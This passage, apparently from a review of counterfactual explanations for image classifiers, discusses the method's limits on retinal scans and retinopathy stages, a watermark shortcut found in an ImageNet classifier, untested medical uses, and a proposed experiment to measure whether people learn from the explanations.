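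The healthy OCT counterfactuals replaced fluid-filled cavities with normal-looking tissue but didn't restore the normal thickness of the retina, which doctors check. The dataset consists mostly of advanced cases, and the researchers suggest that the classifier may have learned to recognise these by their texture while ignoring thickness. This would be worth knowing before anyone used it on early disease. However, the diffusion process preserves the rough layout of the original scan, so it may be unable to change the thickness even if the classifier responds to it. Altering only the thickness in real scans would show whether the classifier does.

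The same uncertainty affects the severe stages of retinopathy. In counterfactuals for the two most advanced stages, a five-stage classifier gave the target stage a probability below 0.25, and the images lacked the large haemorrhages and laser scars typical of those stages. Only 480 of the 46,921 training photographs from the main dataset showed these stages. Adding more examples from other datasets to the diffusion model's training didn't solve the problem, so the classifier may not have learned these signs, though the diffusion model may still be unable to draw them.

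### Evidence that people learn from the explanations

In the watermark case, the researchers who had developed the method found the fault themselves. They understood counterfactuals, had access to the training photographs and could look at as many pictures as they liked. The case proves that counterfactuals can reveal a real fault, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary developer would find one this way, because researchers naturally report the faults they found and leave out the hours they spent on pictures that led nowhere.

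They also did not repair the network. Someone could remove the 90 watermarked photographs, retrain the network and test whether adding the watermark still lowered the precision for "granny smith". The retraining experiment with young eagles, wooden spoons and sandals went further by using new photographs to reduce errors found through counterfactuals.

Ilanchezian and colleagues propose several medical uses, including training doctors, supporting difficult diagnoses, and checking whether a classifier relies on a hospital's logo, but they tested none of them. The method takes a little over a minute per image, which would also be a constraint for diagnostic support. For patient education, they suggest showing people with diabetes how their own retina might look under good or poor blood sugar control. This requires particular care because a patient could easily mistake such a realistic picture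 for a forecast. A counterfactual shows what would make the classifier call this eye diseased, but the method does not model how the disease develops in a person over time.

The ImageNet and retinal studies did not include a controlled test of whether participants understood the classifier. Participants judged whether pictures were realistic, showed meaningful features or belonged to a class. An ophthalmologist can recognise every haemorrhage in a counterfactual and still not know which haemorrhages the classifier will overlook.

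To measure understanding, researchers could train a classifier with a known fault, such as a reliance on watermarks, and divide participants at random into three groups. One group would see the classifier's decisions with counterfactuals, another the same decisions with heat maps, and the third the decisions alone. Everyone would then predict the classifier's answers for new photographs, some of them watermarked, and say what they thought was wrong with it. If the first group predicted no better than the third, they would have learned nothing useful about the classifier from the counterfactuals, however realistic the pictures were. Researchers could also compare counterfactuals from a robust network and a diffusion model to see whether the more realistic pictures make the fault easier or harder to find.
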